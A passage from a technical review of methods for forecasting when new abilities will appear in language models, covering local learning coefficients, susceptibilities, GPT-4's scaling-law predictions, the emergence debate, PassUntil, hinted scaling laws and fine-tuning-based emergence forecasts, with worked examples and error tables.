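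The Hessian trace, the sum of the loss landscape's curvature over all directions, also peaked before generalisation and fell with the LLC. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace rose. The trace, which is simpler, was therefore about as useful as the LLC for advance warning.

In the regression network of Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries that the LLC revealed. The LLC may therefore be more informative about some changes, but neither study tested how well the two measures work as alarms. Cullen and colleagues report curves averaged over 100 runs, without a threshold or lead times for individual runs. A peak in that average may be much harder to recognise in a single noisy run.

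Their theory also does not establish that the LLC falls during grokking, so the evidence for a decline is experimental. The theory describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. But for the network in the experiment, which had 1,024 hidden neurons, their formulas give the generalising solution the higher LLC, about 81,000 compared with at most about 27,000 for the memorising one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising figure treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also describe the generalising figure as a reference value that trained networks may fall below.

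Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could predict the timing of grokking. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. If grokking works similarly, the logarithm of the delay between memorising and generalising should change linearly with the difference in free energy between the two states.

Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their delays showed the slope that Lakkapragada expected, but the points were widely scattered around the line, giving a low R². It is also unclear whether the slope's direction supports the prediction, because the fitted line slopes down while the formula as printed implies an upward slope. A second test, on 60 tiny networks that each go through several transitions, was inconclusive because the slope changed sign when Lakkapragada used a different rule to detect the transitions.

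The chemical analogy also suggests why the prediction was poor. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting and final states, not on their difference in energy, and the same difference can occur with a high or a low barrier. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work.

Even with a better fit, this would not be a forecast, because the calculation uses the LLC from both before and after grokking. It also excludes the 332 networks that did not grok, so it provides no information about false alarms.

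### Individual heads and individual tokens

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show where a change is happening or what kind of text it affects. Refined versions address this. A weight-refined LLC comes from varying only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code.

Wang and colleagues applied both to the 16 attention heads of the same small language model. The heads' curves were similar early in training, then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, and previous-token heads and induction heads were separated from heads that had memorised common token sequences. Using the data-refined version, the researchers distinguished two induction heads that otherwise looked almost identical and found that one mattered more for code.

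The method also helped reveal a previously unknown circuit. Some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple token sequences midway through training. Further experiments indicated that they had begun to support second-layer heads that predict more complex patterns, including nested brackets. Monitoring for unfamiliar abilities would require discoveries like this. But Wang and colleagues write that they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing their curves throughout training, so the analysis is retrospective.

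Susceptibilities go down to single predictions. The sampler again makes small random changes to the weights, and researchers record two things: how much changes to one head raise the overall loss, and how much the loss on a particular token rises compared with the average. The susceptibility is

χ = −covariance(rise in overall loss from changing the head, extra loss on the token).

χ is negative when changes that damage the head also make the token less probable, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

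Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each of the model's heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) turned these into a two-dimensional map in which tokens with similar values lie close together. They drew the map for the small language model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 of training. Repeated sequences separated from other tokens as the induction circuit formed. The map also showed a cluster of spaces and line breaks, which the researchers trace to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting them. Four snapshots are far too few to measure a lead time, and a person still had to work out what each cluster meant.

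Later work uses susceptibilities to influence training rather than forecast it. *Patterning* (2026) re-weights the training data to change how the induction circuit forms. If that works reliably, researchers could speed up or delay a transition and test whether the timing of an alarm shifts with it.

### Models with billions of parameters

The largest models with published LLC estimates by late 2026 appear to be the Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). For susceptibilities, the largest is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The aim was to remove biases from this reward model, which scores other models' answers during their training.

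Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates against how much each model could be compressed. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. A checkpoint with a higher LLC should need finer rounding, because fewer changes to its weights are harmless. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the relationship was almost linear (R² = 0.98). This supports the estimates, although both quantities rose during training, which would produce some correlation anyway.

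Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. In Pythia's billion-parameter model, the usual sampler settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimates may not describe the loss landscape around the checkpoint. When Ji and colleagues strengthened the pull toward the checkpoint enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull, not the loss.

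They therefore restricted the changes to a region where predictions stayed nearly the same, and examined 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints. For comparison, they had already identified a circuit for matching brackets by disabling components and measuring the damage. They computed two quantities for each component:

- Total curvature, which increases when any direction becomes steeper.
- A count of the directions that the data constrain, which is close to what the LLC measures.

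From one checkpoint to the next, changes in total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance. For components of the bracket circuit, the count's correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important as directions that already mattered grew steeper. The same kind of change turns *x*² + *y*² into 100*x*² + *y*², and by design the LLC is the same for both. An alarm based on the LLC could therefore miss a circuit that strengthens without involving new directions.

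Most of curvature's 0.51 came from a trend common to the whole model. Matching each component's curvature with the typical component's importance, instead of that component's own importance, still gave 0.50. The study also compares changes over the same interval, so it tests for a coincident signal rather than a leading one. The model learned to match brackets gradually and reached only about 60% accuracy, so there was no sudden transition to forecast.

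### No scored forecast so far

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have used the LLC to forecast a transition and scored the lead time. None of the work above fixed an alarm rule, applied it to new runs and counted the false alarms. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* did publish the threshold and lead times for its commutator defect, which made it possible to see that the defect was a poor guide to timing.

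The LLC could be fairly tested as an alarm in two-layer networks like those Hoogland and Howe studied. The alarm could go off when the LLC is at least a fixed percentage below its highest value so far at two checkpoints in a row. Networks that cannot learn to copy, like those Howe trained, could serve as negative runs. The test would have to compare the LLC with Howe's previous-token score, which takes far less computation, and with simple curvature. Even if the LLC only matched them, it could be applied to abilities whose mechanism is unknown, though the alarm would not show which ability was about to appear.

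## GPT-4: predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Unlike hidden progress measures, circuits and the LLC, a forecast fitted to smaller models can be ready before the large training run starts, and it requires no understanding of the network's internals. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's forecast for its language model GPT-4.

### Scaling laws for the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or its compute. OpenAI used this one for the loss:

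*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is compute and *b* is negative. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes, because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The rest shrinks by the same factor every time compute grows tenfold. If *b* were −0.05, each tenfold increase would leave 89% of the reducible part, and a 10,000-fold increase would leave 63%. On logarithmic axes the reducible part is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

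To make a forecast, a developer trains a series of small models with the same method, fits the three constants, and uses the formula to calculate the loss at the compute planned for the large model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI did this with models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results from the run.

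Delphi, a more open project, has since done something similar. It is a series of language models trained with the same recipe, using from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that a forecast registered in advance, using 1/300 of the largest model's training compute, came within 0.2% of that model's final loss.

### The pass-rate forecast

The loss averages over everything a model might write, so OpenAI also forecast one particular ability. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and OpenAI found that it approximately followed

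−average of log(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*),

where the average is over a set of problems, and α and *k* are positive constants.

Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a small model and *k* is 0.2. Using a thousand times more compute multiplies the left-hand side by 1000^(−0.2), or about 0.25, which lowers it to about 1. The typical pass rate then rises from *e*^(−4), or 1.8%, to *e*^(−1), or 37%. Someone who tried each problem once with the small model would have seen it fail almost every time, yet both models lie on the formula's smooth curve.

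Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to hard problems. If a model solves half the problems every time and the other half 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 50.5%, but its typical pass rate, as OpenAI defines it, is only 10%. So forecasting this quantity accurately is not quite the same as forecasting the benchmark score.

The formula also fails when the pass rate is zero, because the logarithm is then infinite, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It judged difficulty by the smaller models' results, left out the 15 hardest problems, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report shows the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the other predictions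 were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished and used only information available before it began, so in principle it could have made them before the run started. But the problems it left out matter most for a warning, because a capability transition is most likely to surprise people where small models never succeed. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

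The same report also includes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models failed. The task, hindsight neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was sensible given the odds. A model that judges by the outcome gets it wrong. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

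### The dispute over emergence

Whether such surprises are common depends partly on what counts as a jump. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if large models have it but small ones don't, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is one of them.

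Another benchmark, the Word in Context test, shows how a flat trend can mislead experts. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type trained with about eight times the compute, later beat chance.

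Results from small models can even be misleading about whether a technique helps or hurts larger ones. Wei and colleagues report that further training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion. They also caution that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when all *L* of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

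accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, the model makes one and a half fewer mistakes per answer, and its score rises from 11% to 60%.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are a product of strict scoring. It used GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same outputs were scored by wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With the strict score but many more test problems, even the smallest models were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than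 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give full credit or none. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a sufficiently strict score.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in ever larger models. That is a stronger claim than the experiments support. The argument shows that abilities look more predictable under scores that are not all-or-nothing, but, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, it does not make all-or-nothing scores illegitimate.

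Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a substitute metric that rises smoothly does not explain away a sudden rise in the score people care about. For safety, that score is often all-or-nothing. A program written to break into a network is of little use to an attacker if one essential line is wrong. If the success rate rises from 11% to 60%, an attack that usually failed now usually works, and it doesn't help defenders to know that accuracy per token rose gradually.

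A smooth measure, such as accuracy per token, could still serve as a leading indicator of a jump in the strict one. In the table, accuracy per token has reached 0.80 while nearly nine in ten answers fail. The forecaster would need to know how many tokens have to be right, however, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that real errors are not independent.

Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models throughout training on two large multiple-choice exams, one English and one Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. All three began to improve markedly only when the training loss fell below a certain threshold.

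Such a threshold would be useful for forecasting, because a scaling law for the loss gives the compute at which the next model will cross it. But researchers can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a related tendency for models with the same loss to have the same abilities, including abilities that nobody could have predicted. A developer could use this to forecast that a new model will match an existing one, but not to predict the abilities of the first model to reach a given loss, which is the case that matters at the frontier. The tendency also has exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss performed very differently.

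Chance can also cause jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared Pythia models that differed in their random starting point. At the smallest sizes, some learned a repetition task and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it, though at different times. A graph with one model per size could therefore show a sudden jump merely because the small model had an unlucky starting point. The study counts an ability as present once the correct token is the model's top choice. This all-or-nothing rule could itself produce a jump, but it is a less convincing explanation for models that still had not learned the task when training ended.

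Berti and colleagues argue that benchmark curves cannot settle the dispute. They think the strongest evidence that an ability is emergent is a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it, as the induction circuit explains copying. They report that nobody has checked most of the 137 abilities for such a mechanism.

### Sampling until a pass

If small models have tiny but real pass rates, a more sensitive test might find them. Hu and colleagues developed one called PassUntil:

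1. Sample an answer to a problem and check it immediately.
2. Continue until *r* answers have passed, where *r* is 1 or 2, or until a limit such as 100,000 attempts.
3. Estimate the pass rate as *r* / *K*, where *K* is the number of attempts.

If the first pass comes at attempt 20,000, the estimated pass rate is 0.005%. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would almost certainly have recorded zero.

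Hu and colleagues prove that this is a maximum likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. It is still too high on average when *r* is small, because a lucky early pass raises the estimate a lot. For a problem with a true pass rate of 1%, the estimates would average about 4.7% with *r* = 1 and 1.9% with *r* = 2. With *r* = 1, the proportional error is larger at lower pass rates, so weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

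To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size *N*, with the same exponent for every token. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives

pass rate = exp(−*c* × *N*^(−α)).

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, with model size *N* in place of compute. Plotting log(−log(pass rate)) against log *N* should give a straight line.

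Researchers trained two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on code and text, and predicted the largest model's results from those of the smaller models. For one forecast, they fitted a single curve to each benchmark. For the other, they fitted a curve to each problem and averaged the curves, using the loss on the correct answer to help with problems that small models almost never solved.

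| Benchmark | Actual pass rate | One curve per benchmark | One curve per problem | Relative error, one curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues report in their abstract is the smallest of the four. The more elaborate forecast was off by almost a fifth on Emoji Movie, a task that others had cited as a case of emergence, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji.

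The extrapolation was also short. The largest model used for the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, and the target model was only 1.6 times bigger. Since training data grew in proportion to model size, the target used about 2.6 times the compute, compared with at least 1,000 times in OpenAI's forecast. The target's pass rates were all still below 6%. The experiment shows that small models improve measurably before an ordinary test detects anything, but it did not cover a jump in any of these abilities.

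Some abilities grew faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples. Five showed what they call accelerated emergence, where the exponent α itself increases with model size. On the other three, the smallest models had no passes in 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to tell.

Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a multi-step reasoning task follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits performance. Instead of attributing this behavior to multi-step reasoning, they propose that a network contains several circuits for the same task and that the best one determines the result.

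A made-up example shows why this would be dangerous for a forecaster. At the size of the largest model available, circuit A solves the task 0.7% of the time and circuit B 0.0006% of the time, but B improves much faster with size (α is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B):

| Model size | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 74% |

All the models tested so far would show only A, so even a perfect fit to them would predict 4.3% at a hundred times the size, when the actual score would be 74%. Curves based on two circuits matched the five tasks better. But Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial, and they fitted these curves to existing results instead of predicting new ones.

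PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing produces plenty of passes, and it can be extremely expensive. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a single pass takes 100,000 attempts on average. This is affordable for a short program, but *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At the same pass rate, one pass would cost an average of $300 million to $500 million.

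### How often extrapolation fails

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability is lost on multiple-choice tests. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

On their main example, a science exam, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. The share dropped to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the available options added up to 1, and it fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong. They found a similar pattern on the other benchmarks.

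Scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of the most likely wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. A forecaster has to predict both probabilities, and there is no obvious reason for the second to follow a smooth curve. Schaeffer had recommended the Brier score a year earlier as a way to make sudden jumps disappear, but it did not restore predictability, so even a smooth score can be hard to predict.

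*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how often a simple curve describes the relationship between benchmark scores and loss. It reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of that relationship. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

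The 39% is the share of tasks that fit a simple curve. The study did not count how many forecasts came true. Some of the other 28 tasks may be more predictable than others, since performance that stays flat and then rises may still follow an S-shaped curve. But to give a warning, forecasters would have to extend that curve from its flat part, which is very difficult.

A trend that fits well in one study may also not hold in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction with scale in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. In another comparison, changing only the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets appeared better.

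Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed. The logarithm of accuracy then followed a simple power law in compute on several popular benchmarks. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting the loss and converting it to accuracy, because errors compound across the two steps. In the conference version, Krajewski et al. (2026) extrapolated to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger.

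The two findings are compatible because Lourie and colleagues compared results across different datasets and setups, whereas Krajewski and colleagues controlled the recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly notes that accuracy often follows a power law under controlled conditions, but that forecasts of benchmark performance are otherwise much less reliable than forecasts of loss. Developers can control their own recipe, but outsiders see only finished models from different companies and mostly have to rely on trend lines across releases.

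Even the controlled result applies mainly to abilities that have already appeared. As van Adrichem and colleagues point out, the direct fits of Krajewski and colleagues use only models that score above chance. These fits can help predict how fast a known ability will improve, but they are little use for predicting when a missing ability will appear.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with something more flexible, a small neural network trained on public checkpoints from many models to learn how scores usually develop. On 66 tasks, including some where scores level off or fall with scale, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the average could be low even if the method badly mispredicts the few tasks where scores jump, which are the ones where a warning matters most.

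### Giving small models part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues deal with scores near zero by making the test easier. They give the model varying amounts of a correct solution. In masking, for example, they hide some of the solution's words at random. The hint level *H* runs from 0 (the original test) to 1 (the full solution without the final answer).

Small models that fail a test can get some answers right when given hints. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, Delphi models score near zero until training compute reaches about 10^22 operations. Given half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scores above 7%. Success with hints therefore appears at about a thousandth of the compute needed for success without them, which makes it a leading indicator across model sizes.

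To turn this into a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues fit one S-shaped curve to all the results together:

accuracy = the larger of *F* and *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃).

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, *F* is a minimum score, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Because *C* and *H* are added, a larger hint has the same effect as a larger model. The many results with hints determine the shape of the curve, and setting *H* to 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

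The best result used another kind of hint, in which a second model that has seen the solution influences each token the tested model writes. *H* sets the strength of that influence. A forecast from Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations was within 3 percentage points of the actual GSM8K score, 25.9%, of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

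Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across three benchmarks, for Delphi and several families of released models. The largest improvement was on a set of competition mathematics problems. The standard curve, based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100%, but that model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

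There are also reasons for caution about false alarms with hints. The main comparison excludes every combination of model family and benchmark in which all the models scored zero, on the grounds that prediction is then trivial. But those are the cases in which a forecast could wrongly indicate that an ability will appear. All the target models also existed already, whereas OpenAI and the Delphi team had registered their forecasts in advance.

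Random variation between training runs also affects forecast accuracy. The average error of the Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points with several runs at most compute budgets, compared with 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget. A developer can afford extra small runs, but people who study released models usually get one model per size.

van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could work for agents, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the job, but they have not tested this. (Fine-tuning, which gives a weak model extra training on the task instead of a hint, is another way to raise its score above zero.) Their method also needs a correct, readable solution to every problem. It can forecast when models will manage something that people or other models can already do, and it has nothing to work with for an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated.

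## Fine-tuning weak models to predict what stronger ones will do

Like hints, fine-tuning on a task can raise a weak model's score above zero. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to address the hardest version of the forecasting problem, where every available model scores at chance on a task and the forecaster has to predict how much stronger a model must be to do better. OpenAI's pass-rate forecast avoided this case by excluding problems that the small models never solved.

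### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues measured a model's strength by its training loss, because models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses matched. They used OpenLLaMA, an open series of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. A model's score on a task stays at chance until its loss falls to a certain value, called the elbow, and then rises. After fine-tuning on the task, scores follow the same pattern, but the elbow comes at a higher loss, so the rise begins in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples move the elbow to a still higher loss.

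The forecast extrapolates this shift backwards, to a model with no fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune several weak checkpoints on different amounts of task data. For one benchmark, this took 78 runs: six checkpoints with 13 samples of data each.
2. Describe the score by a flat line that turns into a rising one:

   score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

   where *L* is the model's loss before fine-tuning, *B* the chance score, *A* the slope after the elbow, and *E* the loss at the elbow.
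3. Let the elbow depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

   *E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*.

Researchers fit the emergence law by estimating *A*, *B*, *k*, α and *C* together from all the scores, giving more weight to runs with few examples because they are closest to the case of interest. They then calculate *E* for the handful of examples in an ordinary test prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to beat chance without fine-tuning.

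The last step can't use *D* = 0, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The exact value of *D* matters little, as values from one example to several times the number in the prompt gave similar forecasts.

Suppose the fit gives *k* = 0.01, α = 2 and *C* = 1.80. The elbow is at a loss of 2.53 nats with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.19 with 500, and 1.83 with only the five examples in the prompt. If the available checkpoints have losses between 2.0 and 2.4, all of them beat chance after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, some do after 500, and none does without fine-tuning. The forecast is that the ability will appear without fine-tuning when a model's loss falls to 1.83.

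### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to locate the true elbow. They tested the law on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on many subjects) and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical).

| Benchmark | Predicted elbow (nats) | True elbow | Error | 90% interval |
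|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 |

All four errors are below 0.1 nats, the limit that Snell and colleagues set for a successful forecast. That limit is fairly loose. In Meta's Llama 2 series, the loss fell by 0.1 nats between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, which were trained on the same amount of text. If OpenLLaMA improves at a similar rate, a forecast within the limit could misstate the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6.

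The 90% intervals missed the true elbow on two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and CoLA. The CoLA miss is more worrying for early warning because the ability appeared in a weaker model than any the interval covered.

To find out how early they could have made each forecast, Snell and colleagues left out the latest checkpoints and fitted the law again. The errors, in nats, were:

| Latest checkpoints left out | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
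|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

The reach of a forecast is the compute of the first model to beat chance divided by the compute of the strongest model the forecast needed. The reach was 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

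The GSM8K figure relies on the success in the bottom row, which follows a narrow failure in the row above. If only the forecasts before that failure were counted, prediction would require a checkpoint with three times as much training, and the reach would drop to about 1.3.

Forecasts also failed without much warning. Leaving out a single checkpoint raised the CommonsenseQA error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, and the uncertainty estimate for that fit put 95% of the probability at least 0.858 nats from the true value. The choice of fine-tuning examples could matter as much. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of each size, and on CommonsenseQA, using only the first set of samples gave an error of 1.557 nats, while using only the second gave 0.035. A forecaster might reject a prediction that is off by a whole nat as implausible, but one that is off by 0.1 or 0.2 nats would look plausible.

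### Two applications

Snell and colleagues first applied the law to comparing training data. A second OpenLLaMA series was trained on a different mixture of text, and they used the 3-billion-parameter models to predict which series would beat chance on MMLU first. To make the losses comparable, they measured both series on the same separate collection of text. The predicted elbows were 2.254 nats for the first series and 2.311 for the second, and the actual elbows were 2.226 and 2.318. The prediction that the second series would beat chance first was correct, although a random guess would have been right half the time.

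The second application was to APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning these three models, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 250 to 500 billion. Another method of estimating the uncertainty gave an interval of 225 to 830 billion. They could not check the forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters. The forecast also assumes that Meta would have trained larger models on the same text, which reportedly was not optimised for code. A model trained on more code might gain the ability at a much smaller size.

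### From compute to calendar time

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research institute updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor *r* is

months = 12 × log *r* / log *g*.

For *r* = 4 and *g* = 5, this is 12 × 1.386 / 1.609, or about 10 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year for the growth rate, which leads to these lead times:

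| Benchmark | Reach in compute | Months at 5× a year | Range (6× to 4× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 11 | 10–13 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 10 | 9–12 |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 6 | 6–7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 5 | 4–6 |

At the same rate, the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast corresponds to 4.3 years. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their own forecasts don't extend nearly that far ahead, and that high-stakes decisions may need forecasts that do.

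The table counts months from when a frontier model with the lower compute exists, and fine-tuning and analysis use up some of that time. These figures also hold only if developers follow the trend in small steps. A developer whose next model uses ten times the compute of its last could pass the elbow without having had a model close enough to predict it.

Growth in training compute may slow, which would lengthen the warning. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown 1.4 times a year and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year (5 / 1.4), and a fourfold increase would take 13 months.

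Better training methods shorten the warning time that fine-tuning gives. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. So an ability can arrive before compute has grown fourfold.

### What the forecast depends on

To use this method, someone has to name the ability in advance and collect training examples for it. Useful samples often needed at least a few hundred examples. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues trained models on its test questions and scored them on a separate set. For an ability such as breaking into networks, experts would have to write or record the examples, and the fine-tuned model might be dangerous. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

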